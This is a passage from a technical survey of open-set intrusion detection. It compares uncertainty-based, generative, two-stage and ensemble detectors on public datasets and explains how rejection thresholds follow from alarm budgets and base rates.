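| UNSW-NB15, EVM | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| UNSW-NB15, RPM-Net | 0.795 | 0.868 | 0.856 |

On CIC-IDS2017, RPM-Net and EVM have the same AUROC, but RPM-Net's average precision is more than twice as high. Known flows probably far outnumber unknown ones in that test, so if even a small share of them get high novelty scores, they make up most of the flows flagged as unknown, which barely affects AUROC. RPM-Net also names known attacks far better than EVM does. Adding a third loss, which tightens each class and separates the classes further, raised the AUROC to 0.974 on CIC-IDS2017 and 0.885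 on UNSW-NB15. Separating the known classes did not crowd out the unknown ones in these tests, although *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* warns that it can, possibly because the reciprocal points reserve space for unknown flows in the middle.

### Networks that report their uncertainty

Dropout only approximates Bayesian inference. A Bayesian neural network directly learns a probability distribution for each weight, usually a bell curve with its own mean and spread. To classify a flow, it processes the flow several times, drawing a new set of weights each time.

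Talpini and colleagues use the runs to separate two kinds of doubt. With H for the entropy of a set of probabilities,

model uncertainty = H(average probabilities) − average of the H of each run

If two runs of the model each give 50% to each of two known attacks, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so their difference, the model uncertainty, is zero. The flow is ambiguous, but both runs make the same prediction. If one run instead gives 100% to the first attack and the other gives 100% to the second, the average is still 50% each, but each run has an entropy of zero, so the model uncertainty is 1 bit. Such a flow is more likely to be novel. Measuring model uncertainty is therefore a way to act on Boult and colleagues' warning that uncertain is not the same as unknown.

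Like the dropout score, this one fails if all the runs are confidently wrong together, which Talpini and colleagues note can happen far from the training data in simple networks. Their own version, UC-BNN, therefore adds a distance check. It measures each embedding's Mahalanobis distance d from the average of the training embeddings and compares it with D, the distance that 99.5% of validation flows stay within. Beyond D, it adds

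correction = 2 × (largest possible entropy) × [1 / (1 + exp(1 − d/D)) − 1/2]

At twice D, the correction is 46% of the largest possible entropy, and at three times D it is 76%. A cap keeps the total from exceeding the maximum.

Talpini and colleagues tested several methods on ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, and on CIC-IDS2017. They treated the most common classes as known and about 30%, 60% or 80% of all classes as unknown. The table shows averages over these three settings. The low-error AUROC covers only thresholds that reject at most 20% of known flows. A perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.1. "Single-pass density" combines an ordinary network with a model of where its training embeddings lie.

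| Method | ToN-IoT: AUROC | ToN-IoT: low-error AUROC | CIC-IDS2017: AUROC | CIC-IDS2017: low-error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Energy score | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Single-pass density | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Random Forest, disagreement among trees | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Bayesian network | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| UC-BNN | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

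Measuring uncertainty clearly helped, and a Random Forest can do this without Bayesian weights because its trees can disagree. It matched UC-BNN at low error rates and took about 1 microsecond per flow, compared with 20 for the Bayesian networks. UC-BNN was steadier across the settings on ToN-IoT, where the Random Forest's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. None of the methods did well on CIC-IDS2017. A limit of 20% is also generous, because no security team could review a fifth of its known traffic.

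The uncertainty estimates were also useful for known classes. As Talpini and colleagues discarded more of the least certain predictions, accuracy on the rest rose steadily for the Bayesian neural networks and the Random Forest. It eventually dropped for ordinary neural networks, because some of their most confident predictions were wrong.

### Generated attacks as an extra class

The most direct way to make a classifier recognise unknown attacks is to add an "unknown" class and train it on examples. Novel attacks are by definition unavailable for training, so designers either borrow attacks from elsewhere or generate them. G-OpenMax, an extension of OpenMax, trains on generated data as its unknown class. Talpini and colleagues object that no one can prepare a model for every possible unknown. They argue that it is enough for the detector to identify ambiguous or novel flows and pass them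 to a person.

Zhong and colleagues' RFG-HELAD shows that the right examples are hard to generate. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial flows and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. RFG-HELAD has two discriminators, one that gives high scores to real flows and one that gives them to artificial flows. It combines the internal values of the first discriminator with those of a contrastively trained classifier, and rejects a flow if its nearest neighbours among the training flows are too far away. It assigns each flow to one of the K known classes or to a single "unknown attack" class, whose flows an administrator would then label in detail.

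In Zhong and colleagues' analysis, if the discriminators are optimal, the generator's loss is lowest when the artificial flows have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. A perfect generator would therefore produce more known traffic, and any help it gives in recognising unknown attacks comes from its imperfections. They acknowledge that the generated distribution is based on known attacks and has "limited representational capabilities". Their main result, an accuracy at least 18.7% higher than the best rival's, comes from tests that mixed unknown attacks with deliberately disguised ones, so it does not measure the contribution of the generated flows separately.

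Zhang and colleagues' comparison is a cleaner test because it included the Open Set Classification Network (OCN), a 2021 design that trains on synthetic unknowns. On CIC-IDS2017, OCN had an AUROC of 0.906, against 0.707 for the plain softmax score. On UNSW-NB15, OCN had 0.782, slightly below softmax's 0.787. The gain on CIC-IDS2017 may come from OCN's loss, which also pulls examples of each known class together, rather than from the synthetic unknowns.

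The difference is probably due to how closely the unseen attacks resembled the known ones. The known classes from CIC-IDS2017 included a flooding tool and password guessing against FTP, and the dataset also has several other flooding tools and password guessing against SSH. Flows generated around the known attacks could easily resemble these related attacks. New attacks that resemble known ones are also the most likely to raise an alarm without any special training, so generated examples would mainly make the alarm's label more accurate.

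Generated flows are a poor substitute in at least two situations. If the novel attack looks like benign traffic, as Heartbleed did to the ordinary network, the generator would have to place "unknown" examples among benign flows, and the detector would learn to raise false alarms on benign traffic. If the attack differs in a feature that hardly varies among the known attacks, a generator trained on those attacks will rarely vary it either. Generating every possible combination is impractical, since even one high and one low value for each of 20 features give 2²⁰, or about a million, different flows. Zaro's finding that resistance to altered known attacks did not carry over to new attack families is consistent with these limitations.

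Adding an "unknown" class, like adding any other class, leaves open space. The classifier can still label traffic as benign or as a known attack when that traffic falls in a region with no generated examples.

The generated flows may also be unrealistic. In a real flow, the total number of bytes must equal the number of packets times their average size. If the generator breaks such rules, the classifier can learn to detect these violations, which do not occur in real attacks.

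### Learning from the packets just received

Synthetic attacks can also give a model practice at adapting. Manzoor, Khattar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning*, tried this for electricity substations whose devices exchange measurements and commands over a network. Their detector is a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. Transformers can learn a new task from a few examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Here, the examples are the packets that have just arrived.

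The method has three steps:

1. Manzoor and colleagues mixed the known attacks to create up to 700 synthetic attack classes. They then trained several simple neural networks, which they call weak classifiers, on the enlarged dataset.
2. The weak classifiers label each recent packet, either with a single verdict or with a set of probabilities.
3. The transformer reads the recent packets with these labels, followed by the newest packet, and decides whether the newest one is normal or an attack.

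The transformer trained on many different synthetic classes, so it had to learn to use the examples it was given instead of memorising a few attacks. Detection improved with more synthetic classes, and 700 worked best. Replacing a small share of the weak labels with correct ones during training also helped. That share was about 5% for the version that used probabilities.

The dataset has nine attacks on two types of message: commands and status reports between protective devices, and streams of electrical measurements. Manzoor and colleagues trained on five attacks and tested on the other four. The table shows their best model's accuracy on each unseen attack, first with no earlier attack packets to learn from and then with the maximum number.

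| Unseen attack | First attack packet | With earlier attack packets |
|---|---|---|
| High-rate flooding | 100% | 100% |
| Impersonation that reports a false fault | 100% | 100% |
| Impersonation that reports a false normal state | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Random replay of old messages | 87.1% | 95.6% |

The model made no errors on normal traffic in this test, while every conventional method in the comparison either fell below 80% on at least one attack or misjudged some normal packets. These results are strong, but some of the unseen attacks were less new than others. Random replay resembles inverse replay, which was in the training data, because both resend old messages, although random replay was still among the harder attacks to detect.

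The first column matters most in a substation, where a single false message could open a circuit breaker. Adaptation only helps when an attacker keeps sending packets, so it can't stop an attack that needs just one. It also depends on how accurate the weak classifiers are. The best model still detected over 80% of unseen attacks when the weak classifiers were right only 40% to 50% of the time, but its performance fell sharply when they were less accurate.

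The detector outputs only "normal" or "attack", and Manzoor and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a known attack from a novel one. The recognition rate is therefore undefined, so the table gives detection rates instead. A substation operator who wanted to identify novel attacks would have to pass each alarm to a second classifier that can reject attacks as unknown.

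## Modelling normal traffic first and naming the attack second

Another way to give all three verdicts is to divide the work between two models, a filter that passes on only abnormal flows and an attack classifier that names each of these or labels it unknown. The filter is usually an anomaly detector trained only on benign traffic. It needs no examples of attacks, and its training doesn't lead it to discard features just because they don't help tell the known attacks apart.

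The two tasks can also depend on different information, and a single model would have to learn both at once. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a two-stage detector for attacks on websites, in which both models train on labelled attacks. Eight of the ten most useful features for separating attacks from normal events described earlier behaviour and its context, compared with five of the ten most useful for naming the attack.

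### Models of normal traffic

An autoencoder trained on benign flows rebuilds such flows well, so a poor reconstruction x′ of a flow x suggests that the flow is abnormal:

score = ‖x − x′‖²

Suppose benign flows carry about 100 bytes per packet. An autoencoder that compresses each flow's packet and byte counts into one number can learn this ratio. It will rebuild a flow of 10 packets and 1,000 bytes accurately and a flow of 10 packets and 50,000 bytes badly. But it may also accurately rebuild a flood of 100,000 packets of 100 bytes each, which is far larger than any benign flow, because the flood has the usual ratio.

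An isolation forest repeatedly picks a random feature and splits the training flows at a random value until each flow is alone. Unusual flows end up alone after fewer splits:

score = 2^(−average number of splits / c)

Here c is the number of splits expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 flows. A flow that needs 4 splits on average scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44.

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the benign flows, leaves a small, chosen share of them outside, and treats everything outside as abnormal. A Gaussian mixture model describes benign traffic as a sum of several bell curves and flags low-probability flows. It suits traffic that forms separate clusters. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of flows around a given flow with the density around its neighbours.

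According to *IDSForge* (2026), detectors that compare a single score with a threshold define the boundary of "normal" only through the scoring formula. This boundary is hard for operators to inspect and goes out of date as traffic changes.

### Why industrial networks suit the filter

Controllers in a plant poll their devices, requesting readings at fixed intervals. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) presents a program that measures these intervals from recorded packets. In one dataset it measured 10.12 seconds when the true interval was 10. In SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research, five controllers polled about every 0.297 seconds and the sixth every 0.047 seconds. The polling patterns were the same in separate recordings.

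Even a simple filter can use this regularity. The one in *Efficient Intrusion Detection on Low-Performance Industrial IoT Edge Node Devices* (2019) learns the shortest and longest gap between packets on each connection and checks later gaps against these limits. If a pump normally receives a poll every 9.8 to 10.2 seconds, an attacker's extra command three seconds after a poll falls outside the limits, even if the command itself is ordinary.

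The equipment also changes slowly. Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, notes that operators build industrial facilities to last up to 30 years. Physical readings have limits too, since a tank can't be more than full. Wolsing's detector MinMax, which checks whether readings stay within the range seen in training, found 24 of the 36 attacks on SWaT with seven false alarms. On HAI, another industrial testbed, it found 43 of 50 with three false alarms. On WADI, a water-distribution testbed, it found only 8 of 14, which means many attacks don't push any reading out of its usual range.

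Labelled attacks, by contrast, are scarce. Attackers usually tailor an industrial attack to one plant, and an operator can't safely stage thousands of attacks on working equipment. In Wolsing's tests on data from a miniature gas pipeline, a Random Forest trained on about 48,000 attack packets caught 98.7% of attack packets in the test data, but with 5,000 it caught only about 44%. Some attacks needed far fewer examples, and three were enough for one that used a command code absent from normal traffic. A filter trained only on benign traffic needs no labelled attacks, but the attack classifier behind it still does.

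### Where a model of normal traffic fails

Normal operation includes rare events. In the simulated plant network of *A Machine-Learning Phase Classification Scheme for Anomaly Detection* (2018), manual operations by staff produced anomalies unrelated to any intrusion. Maintenance can also produce such anomalies.

Some plants also switch between several kinds of normal traffic. Markman, Wool and Cardenas (2018), in *Temporal Phase Shifts in SCADA Networks*, found that traffic often passes through distinct phases with sharp transitions, which earlier models handled poorly. A single model broad enough to cover every phase will accept commands from one phase during another. Their model represents the phases separately. It was about as accurate as the earlier general model and accepted much less traffic that it should have rejected.

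New equipment changes the traffic permanently, so the filter needs new training data. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) name this drift, false alarms and poor explanations as reasons why industrial anomaly detectors that do well in theory are seldom deployed. But if an intruder is already in the network, retraining may teach the filter to treat the intrusion as normal.

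The hardest attacks to detect use legitimate commands. Wolsing's example is an order to close a dam's flood gate, which is harmless except in the flooding season. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) constructed disturbances of this kind by altering recorded readings from a simulated chemical process and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. One disturbance imitates an operator who makes small, occasional changes to settings. Another moves related readings together so that they still obey the physics. At the two mildest of four severity levels, every value stays within its instrument's limits, so a limit alarm does not sound.

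Blakely tested 11 detectors with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 0.1% of normal data. At the second severity level on the simulator, the classical statistical detectors caught six of the seven disturbances every time, while the neural networks reached a detection rate of 0.89 or better on only two. A disturbance can therefore be detected even when readings stay within limits, probably because their combination can still be unusual. On the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural networks had the lowest.

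Ordinary computer networks have quiet attacks too, such as the password guessing that Zaro's anomaly detector missed. In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026), an anomaly score separated loud attacks, such as repeated password guessing, from benign logons with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. The AUROC was 0.70 for misuse of valid credentials and 0.64 for slow, low-volume access.

### How the errors of the two models combine

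Let d be the share of novel flows that the filter flags, and u the share of those flagged flows that the attack classifier labels unknown. Then

recognised = d × u

alarm under a wrong name = d × (1 − u)

missed = 1 − d

If the filter catches 80 of 100 novel flows and the classifier labels 70% of those as unknown, the detector recognises 56 as novel, gives 24 a wrong name and misses 20. The other rows of the table show the effect of improving one model by ten percentage points.

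| Filter catches | Classifier labels unknown | Recognised | Wrong name | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 56 | 24 | 20 |
| 90% | 70% | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| 80% | 80% | 64 | 16 | 20 |

The system recognises almost the same number of flows with either improvement, but the better filter halves the number of missed attacks and slightly increases the number of wrong names. An operator who treats every alarm as urgent should improve the filter first, while one whose system responds automatically to the attack's name may prefer the better classifier. The calculation is valid only if u comes from flows that the filter has flagged, because the flows it misses look benign and the classifier might have treated them differently.

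The filter can also discard a known attack that resembles normal traffic before it reaches the classifier, which was trained on labelled examples of that attack. Running both models on every flow and raising an alarm if either one flags it would fix this but cause more false alarms.

A single open-set model with benign traffic as one of its classes does not lose flows at a separate filter, and it can use known attacks to learn the boundary of benign traffic. This may partly explain why CLOSR beat a two-stage design on Lycos2017. The advantages of using two models are mostly practical. An operator can retrain the filter after a change in the plant without changing the attack classifier, and can run a lightweight filter on small devices.

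### MI²DAS and its two pools

*MI²DAS* (Lian and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested a complete multi-stage detector on Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of industrial device traffic with 14 attack types. Its best filter was a two-component Gaussian mixture. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and attack flows, it flagged every attack and 9.5% of normal flows. A one-class support vector machine also flagged every attack, but it flagged 41% of normal flows.

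They then repeated the training with one attack flow for every 100 normal ones, to imitate recordings that nobody has fully checked. The false-positive rate rose only to 11.2% for the two-curve mixture, but from 9.9% to 38.1% for a four-curve mixture. The two-curve mixture is therefore safer if the training data may contain an intrusion.

A perfect detection rate across 14 attack types suggests that the attacks in this dataset are easy to tell from its normal traffic. False alarms would matter more in a real plant. In the balanced test, 91% of flagged flows were attacks. If only one flow in 1,000 were an attack, about 1% of the flows flagged by the same filter would be attacks.

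The next model sorts the flagged flows into a pool of known attacks and a pool of unknown ones. Lian and Guerra-Manzanares divided the 14 attack types into known and unknown in five proportions, from 1 known and 13 unknown to 13 known and 1 unknown, and tested all 5,462 combinations. On average, a Gaussian mixture put 81.3% of known attacks into the correct pool, and LOF put 88.2% of unknown attacks into theirs. These figures come from different models, so they don't describe a single detector. Lian and Guerra-Manzanares suggest a hybrid of the two but did not test one.

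A Random Forest then names the attacks in the known pool, with an accuracy of about 95% in a separate test. Multiplying the stages' rates gives a rough overall estimate. Of 100 known attack flows, the filter would flag all, 81 would reach the known pool and about 77 would get the right name. Of 100 novel flows, LOF would recognise 88, and the Random Forest would give the other 12 a false name. These figures are optimistic because each model was tested separately on clean input. Neither pool is for benign traffic, so in a complete system the filter's false alarms would all be sorted with the attacks. Many would probably land in the unknown pool, which analysts would have to search.

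Devices at the plant send the unknown pool to a central server, where the detector learns new attack types. Analysts label a small seed set, and training then continues in one of two main ways. In self-training, the classifier labels the flows it is most confident about, adds them to its training data and retrains. In active learning, an analyst labels the flows the classifier is least certain about. When the classifier knew four attack types and had to learn the other ten in one step, self-training reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) of 0.886 and an accuracy of 0.900, while active learning reached a macro-F1 of 0.830.

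Lian and Guerra-Manzanares also added the new types in several steps. Macro-F1 fell from 0.913 after the first step to 0.885 after the last when the classifier kept its own labels, and to 0.864 when it used only the analysts' seed labels. The loss is small, but the test pool appears to have contained only attacks. If the pool included benign flows, a self-training classifier could learn a harmless maintenance routine as a new attack type and then raise a false alarm every time it ran.

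### CITADEL and a second stage that can overrule the filter

*CITADEL* detects radio jamming using measurements that Wi-Fi devices already make of how the radio channel changes signals in 52 narrow frequency bands. Its filter is a neural network with 1,362 parameters, small enough to run on a sensor's microcontroller. Unlike the *MI²DAS* filter, it trains on labelled jamming as well as normal traffic. It flagged every eight-second window of known jamming and 8.6% of benign windows.

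A larger classifier on a nearby computer then examines the flagged windows. One of its four classes is benign, so it can cancel the filter's false alarms. It cancelled about 95% of them, leaving a false-positive rate of 0.4% for the whole system. The two designs began with similar false-positive rates, but their final rates differ because this one's second model can label traffic benign.

The strongest of the three novelty signals uses a generative model that rebuilds each window to look like the training data. The classifier processes the original and the rebuilt window, and the signal measures how far its probabilities change:

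signal = sum over the classes k of p(k) × log[p(k) / q(k)]

Here p(k) is the probability of class k for the original window, and q(k) is its probability for the rebuilt one. With two classes, a change from 99% and 1% to 98% and 2% gives a signal of 0.003, while a change to 10% and 90% gives 2.2. A window of known jamming should change little when rebuilt, but a window of a new kind should become something the classifier labels differently.

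The known jamming had three timing patterns and two waveforms. The test used 15 unseen combinations with a new timing pattern or a new waveform. The rebuilding signal alone recognised 94.1% of the new jamming as unknown, but it also labelled 9.2% of known jamming unknown. Averaging it with the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance raised recognition to 97.1% and lowered the error on known jamming to 6.6%. Energy alone recognised only 8.4% of the new jamming and the Mahalanobis distance alone 57.2%, so these two signals help mainly by correcting the stronger rebuilding signal.

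Across the 15 combinations, *CITADEL* gave an average of 2.5% of windows the name of a known type and raised no alarm for 0.3%. One difficult case was a steady jamming signal whose frequency slides up or down. *CITADEL* recognised 75% of it and called the rest "sweeping", a known type.

The filter saves computation by keeping more than 90% of benign windows away from the larger model, but it contributes almost nothing to accuracy. Removing it changed recognition of new jamming by less than 0.1 percentage points. All the tests used one model of jammer in one laboratory, and the thresholds need recalibration at every site.

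The second model also has to train on the kind of traffic that the filter sends it. *CITADEL* retrained part of its generative model on benign windows that the filter had flagged, because these are stranger than ordinary benign windows. The classifier in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* has an "expected" class, made from the benign activity with the highest anomaly scores. When the only attacks it trained on were the three or four per category that the filter had flagged within its alarm limit, it either labelled everything as expected or rejected everything. After training on 200 attacks, it rejected 22.5% of cases and was right about 91% of the rest.

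### Several filters at once

Different models of normal operation miss different attacks, so another way to improve the filter is to combine several. Wolsing did this with nine detectors, all trained only on normal operation, and tested them on the 36 SWaT attacks. Each detector i outputs v(i), which is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. The combination raises an alarm when

w(1)v(1) + w(2)v(2) + … + w(9)v(9) ≥ t

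where the weights w and the threshold t are adjustable. The table compares some of the detectors with some of the combinations.

| Detector or combination | Attacks found, of 36 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MinMax | 24 | 7 |
| Invariant | 31 | 185 |
| GeCo, the best single detector | 31 | 4 |
| Alarm from any of the nine | 33 | 152 |
| Alarms from at least three | 29 | 41 |
| Tuned weights | 31 | 4 |
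| Tuned weights, after adjusting four detectors' alarms | 32 | 2 |

Raising an alarm whenever any detector does finds two more attacks than GeCo but produces 148 more false alarms. The tuned weights match GeCo's counts, and their alarms fit the duration of the attacks better. This modest gain is a best case, because Wolsing tuned the weights on the same labelled attacks that are counted in the table.

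Some of the tuned weights were negative, so an alarm from those detectors made a combined alarm less likely. That helps cancel false alarms in a recording, but a live opponent could deliberately set off such a detector to hide an attack.

The adjustments in the last row take account of timing. For example, Wolsing ignored any alarm from Invariant that lasted ten seconds or less. This cut Invariant's false alarms from 185 to 3, but also cut the attacks it found from 31 to 14. With four detectors adjusted, the any-alarm rule still found 33 attacks, and its false alarms fell from 152 to 40. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing how each detector behaves. None of the nine detectors identifies the type of attack, so a plant would still need a classifier to do that.

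### Moving a detector to another plant

Finding the best weights requires labelled attacks, which a new plant lacks. Wolsing therefore tuned the weights on one testbed and kept them when retraining the nine detectors on the normal operation of another. When moved from SWaT to WADI, the combination found 12 of 14 attacks with one false alarm, while GeCo alone found 11 with no false alarms. In the other direction, both found 31 of 36 attacks, but the combination raised six false alarms and GeCo four. Both testbeds are water systems, which should make the transfer easier.

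In Blakely's results, detectors that ranked high on the simulated process also tended to rank high on the real facility, but their alarm rates did not carry over. This suggests that an operator could reasonably choose a detector based on results from elsewhere but should set its threshold on local data.

A more ambitious approach moves the knowledge of attacks itself. Wang (2026), in *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, transferred a detector between a gas pipeline and a water tank in five steps:

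1. Reduce the features of each plant's traffic to the same number of combined features.
2. Group similar flows within each plant, with one real flow as the representative of each group.
3. Match each group at the new plant to the most similar group at the old one.
4. Learn a transformation that brings matched flows close together.
5. Train a classifier on the old plant's labelled flows after the transformation, and apply it to the new plant.

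Each test changed both the plant and the attack type. The table compares the method with the best result from five ordinary classifiers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, Wang | Accuracy, best ordinary classifier | F1, Wang | F1, best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas: denial of service | Water: crude false readings | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Gas: sophisticated false readings | Water: changed control settings | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
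| Water: denial of service | Gas: crude false readings | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Water: sophisticated false readings | Gas: changed control settings | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The ordinary classifiers were almost useless after the move, so the improvement is large. But an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.87 still means misclassifying 13% to 19% of flows, which would be far too many in a plant where nearly all traffic is normal.

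The method needs no labels from the new plant, but it does need traffic, and in these tests that traffic included the attack that the detector had to find. If nobody has attacked the new plant, its traffic contains only normal groups, and step 3 still matches every one of them to some group at the old plant. A normal routine that exists only at the new plant could therefore be matched to an attack from the old one. The classifier labels traffic only as "normal" or "malicious", so, like Wolsing's combination, it could replace the filter but not the attack classifier.

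## Setting the rejection threshold

An operator can set the rejection threshold by choosing how many false alarms to accept, which depends mainly on how many people are available to examine them. The operator can't tune the threshold to catch the next novel attack, because no examples of that attack exist to test it on.

### From an alarm budget to a threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide how many false alarms the staff can examine each day.
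2. Divide that number by the number of benign flows a day to get the permitted false-positive rate.
3. Score benign flows that played no part in training, and set the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it. If a second threshold separates known attacks from unknown ones, set it in the same way on known attacks kept out of training.
4. Keep the threshold fixed, run the detector on traffic recorded later, and check that the alarm rate still matches.

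Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day and its staff can examine 100 false alarms a day. The permitted rate is 0.01%, so in a calibration set of 500,000 benign flows the threshold lies just below the 50th-highest score. With only 5,000 calibration flows, half a flow would be expected above the threshold, which is too few to place it. Step 4 guards against changes in the traffic. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.6% on later traffic, this network has 6,000 more false alarms a day.

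*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security teams, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000. Those counts include all kinds of alerts, so novelty alerts can make up only part of them. Several detectors also have to share one false-alarm budget because their false alarms add up, as they did in Corsini and Yang's union of twelve detectors. A detector in a plant may make fewer decisions. One that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so the 0.1% budget that Blakely used allows about three false alarms a day, and 1% would allow about 29.

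A fixed budget for false alarms can change which detector looks best. Canale (*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, 2026) simulated a large company's network, modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Signatures found 73% of the attacks with 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% when limited to 100 a day. A method that combined weak signals about each person or device found 49% when limited to ten a day. Canale also set thresholds on three simulated networks and tested them on seven others, where combining signals still beat hand-tuned rules. The simulation logs everything perfectly, so Canale treats the good results as best cases. Meeting a budget also does not guarantee that a detector will catch new attacks. One complete system found 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17% of attack types not used to tune it.

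### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 200 of the 1,000,000 daily flows belong to a novel attack and the detector flags 152 of them, or 76%. The share of alarms that are real is

real share = (attack flows × detection rate) / (attack flows × detection rate + benign flows × false-positive rate)

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
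|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | about 10,000 | 152 | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 76% | 100 | 152 | 60% |
| 0.01% | 30% | 100 | 60 | 38% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 100 | 10 | 9% |

The second row is optimistic, since a stricter threshold also loses attack flows. The last two rows show how much that loss matters.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for a small site with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day. He assumed that each intrusion affects about ten records and grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. The false-positive rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson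 admitted that his frequencies were assumptions. Still, a 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, names this effect as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

His example also shows that the share of alarms that are real matters as well as the total number. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, his site would have 100 false alarms a day, which a team might manage to examine, but only about 2% of all alarms would be real. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggests that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Anyone setting an alarm budget should therefore check both the daily count and the likely share of real alarms.

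Grouping alarms by device reduces the work but can lower the share of items staff review that are real. Suppose 400 devices each produce 2,500 flows a day and the novel attack involves two of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, every device has about 25 false alarms, so grouping by device does not narrow the search. At 0.01%, if false alarms occur independently, about 88 devices have at least one. Staff open about 90 cases instead of 252 alarms, but only two of the cases are real.

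Requiring at least three alarms per device would make most cases real in the same example, because fewer than one benign device a day would have that many false alarms. The attack would still meet this requirement if the detector caught only 5% of its flows, as long as the alarms were spread over both devices. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a new backup routine can set off dozens on one machine. The requirement also excludes attacks that need only a single message, since they never reach three alarms.

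Canale uses a more flexible rule. Each signal has a weight w between 0 and 1, and it raises the risk r of a person or device to

new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Three signals of weight 0.4 raise the risk from 0 to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.78, which is above Canale's alarm level of 0.7. Rules that fire often get less weight, and the risk halves every six hours without a new signal.

Costs offer another way to choose a threshold. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) values a false alarm at one minute of work and a missed attack at ten minutes of downtime. With attacks making up 1% of events, it gives an alarm threshold of

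(1 × 0.99) / (1 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.91

This formula suits a probability computed as if attacks and benign events were equally common. The paper applies it to a posterior probability, which normally already reflects how rare attacks are. If it does, the formula counts that rarity twice, and the threshold should instead be 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. The threshold also depends heavily on the cost of a missed attack, which few plants can estimate.

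### Two thresholds, different errors

A detector with three verdicts needs an alarm threshold, which separates benign traffic from attacks, and a novelty threshold, which separates known attacks from unknown ones. The two thresholds affect different cells in the table of states and verdicts.

| Change | Benign flows | Known attacks | Novel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter alarm threshold | Fewer false alarms | More missed | More missed |
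| Novelty threshold that gives fewer "unknown" verdicts | More of the false alarms carry an attack's name | Fewer labelled unknown | More given a known attack's name |

A single open-set model may use one novelty threshold to separate unknown attacks from both benign traffic and known attacks. That threshold must then keep the share of benign flows flagged as unknown within budget, perhaps 0.01%, even though staff might accept 5% of known attacks being labelled unknown. Setting one threshold for flows the classifier would call benign and another for flows it would call attacks removes this conflict.

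Known attacks labelled unknown take up staff time and can make novel ones harder to find. If a familiar flood produces 20,000 flows in a day and the novelty threshold rejects 5% of them, 1,000 flood flows join the unknown queue. If the classifier also recognises 70% of the 152 novel flows that raised an alarm, it adds 106 of them to the queue. Only about one in ten of these flows is novel, and false alarms would lower that share further. Grouping helps here too, because most flows from the same flood are still labelled correctly. But if staff give a whole group its most common label, an intruder could hide a new attack by launching a flood from the same machine.

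### One threshold per class

A single novelty threshold can treat known classes unequally. Suppose the calibration data contain 9,500 flood flows, which lie close together, and 500 web-attack flows, which are scattered. A threshold that rejects 5% of all flows could reject every web attack and no floods. A separate threshold for each class, set to reject 5% of that class, avoids this. *UDFS* (2025), an encrypted-traffic classifier, sets each class's threshold at a percentile of the distances from its training flows to its centre, then tightens the threshold for classes that are easily confused with others.

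Giving each class its own threshold does not always improve the overall result. In *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), which used images, separate thresholds slightly improved average accuracy over known and unknown classes in one comparison, but a carefully tuned single threshold was better on average in another. A scattered class needs a generous threshold, so a novel flow nearest to it is more likely to be labelled as that class. The percentiles used to set thresholds are also unreliable for small classes.

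A class threshold can also improve detection of a known class that the classifier rarely predicts. *A Calibrated and Explainable Bimodal Machine Learning Framework for Hybrid Intrusion Detection* (2026) set the threshold for cross-site scripting at a probability of 0.30, which raised the share of these attacks it caught from 40% to 64%. The framework kept false positives below 1%, but on a network with a million flows a day, that limit still allows almost 10,000 false alarms a day.

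### Choosing how much traffic to reject

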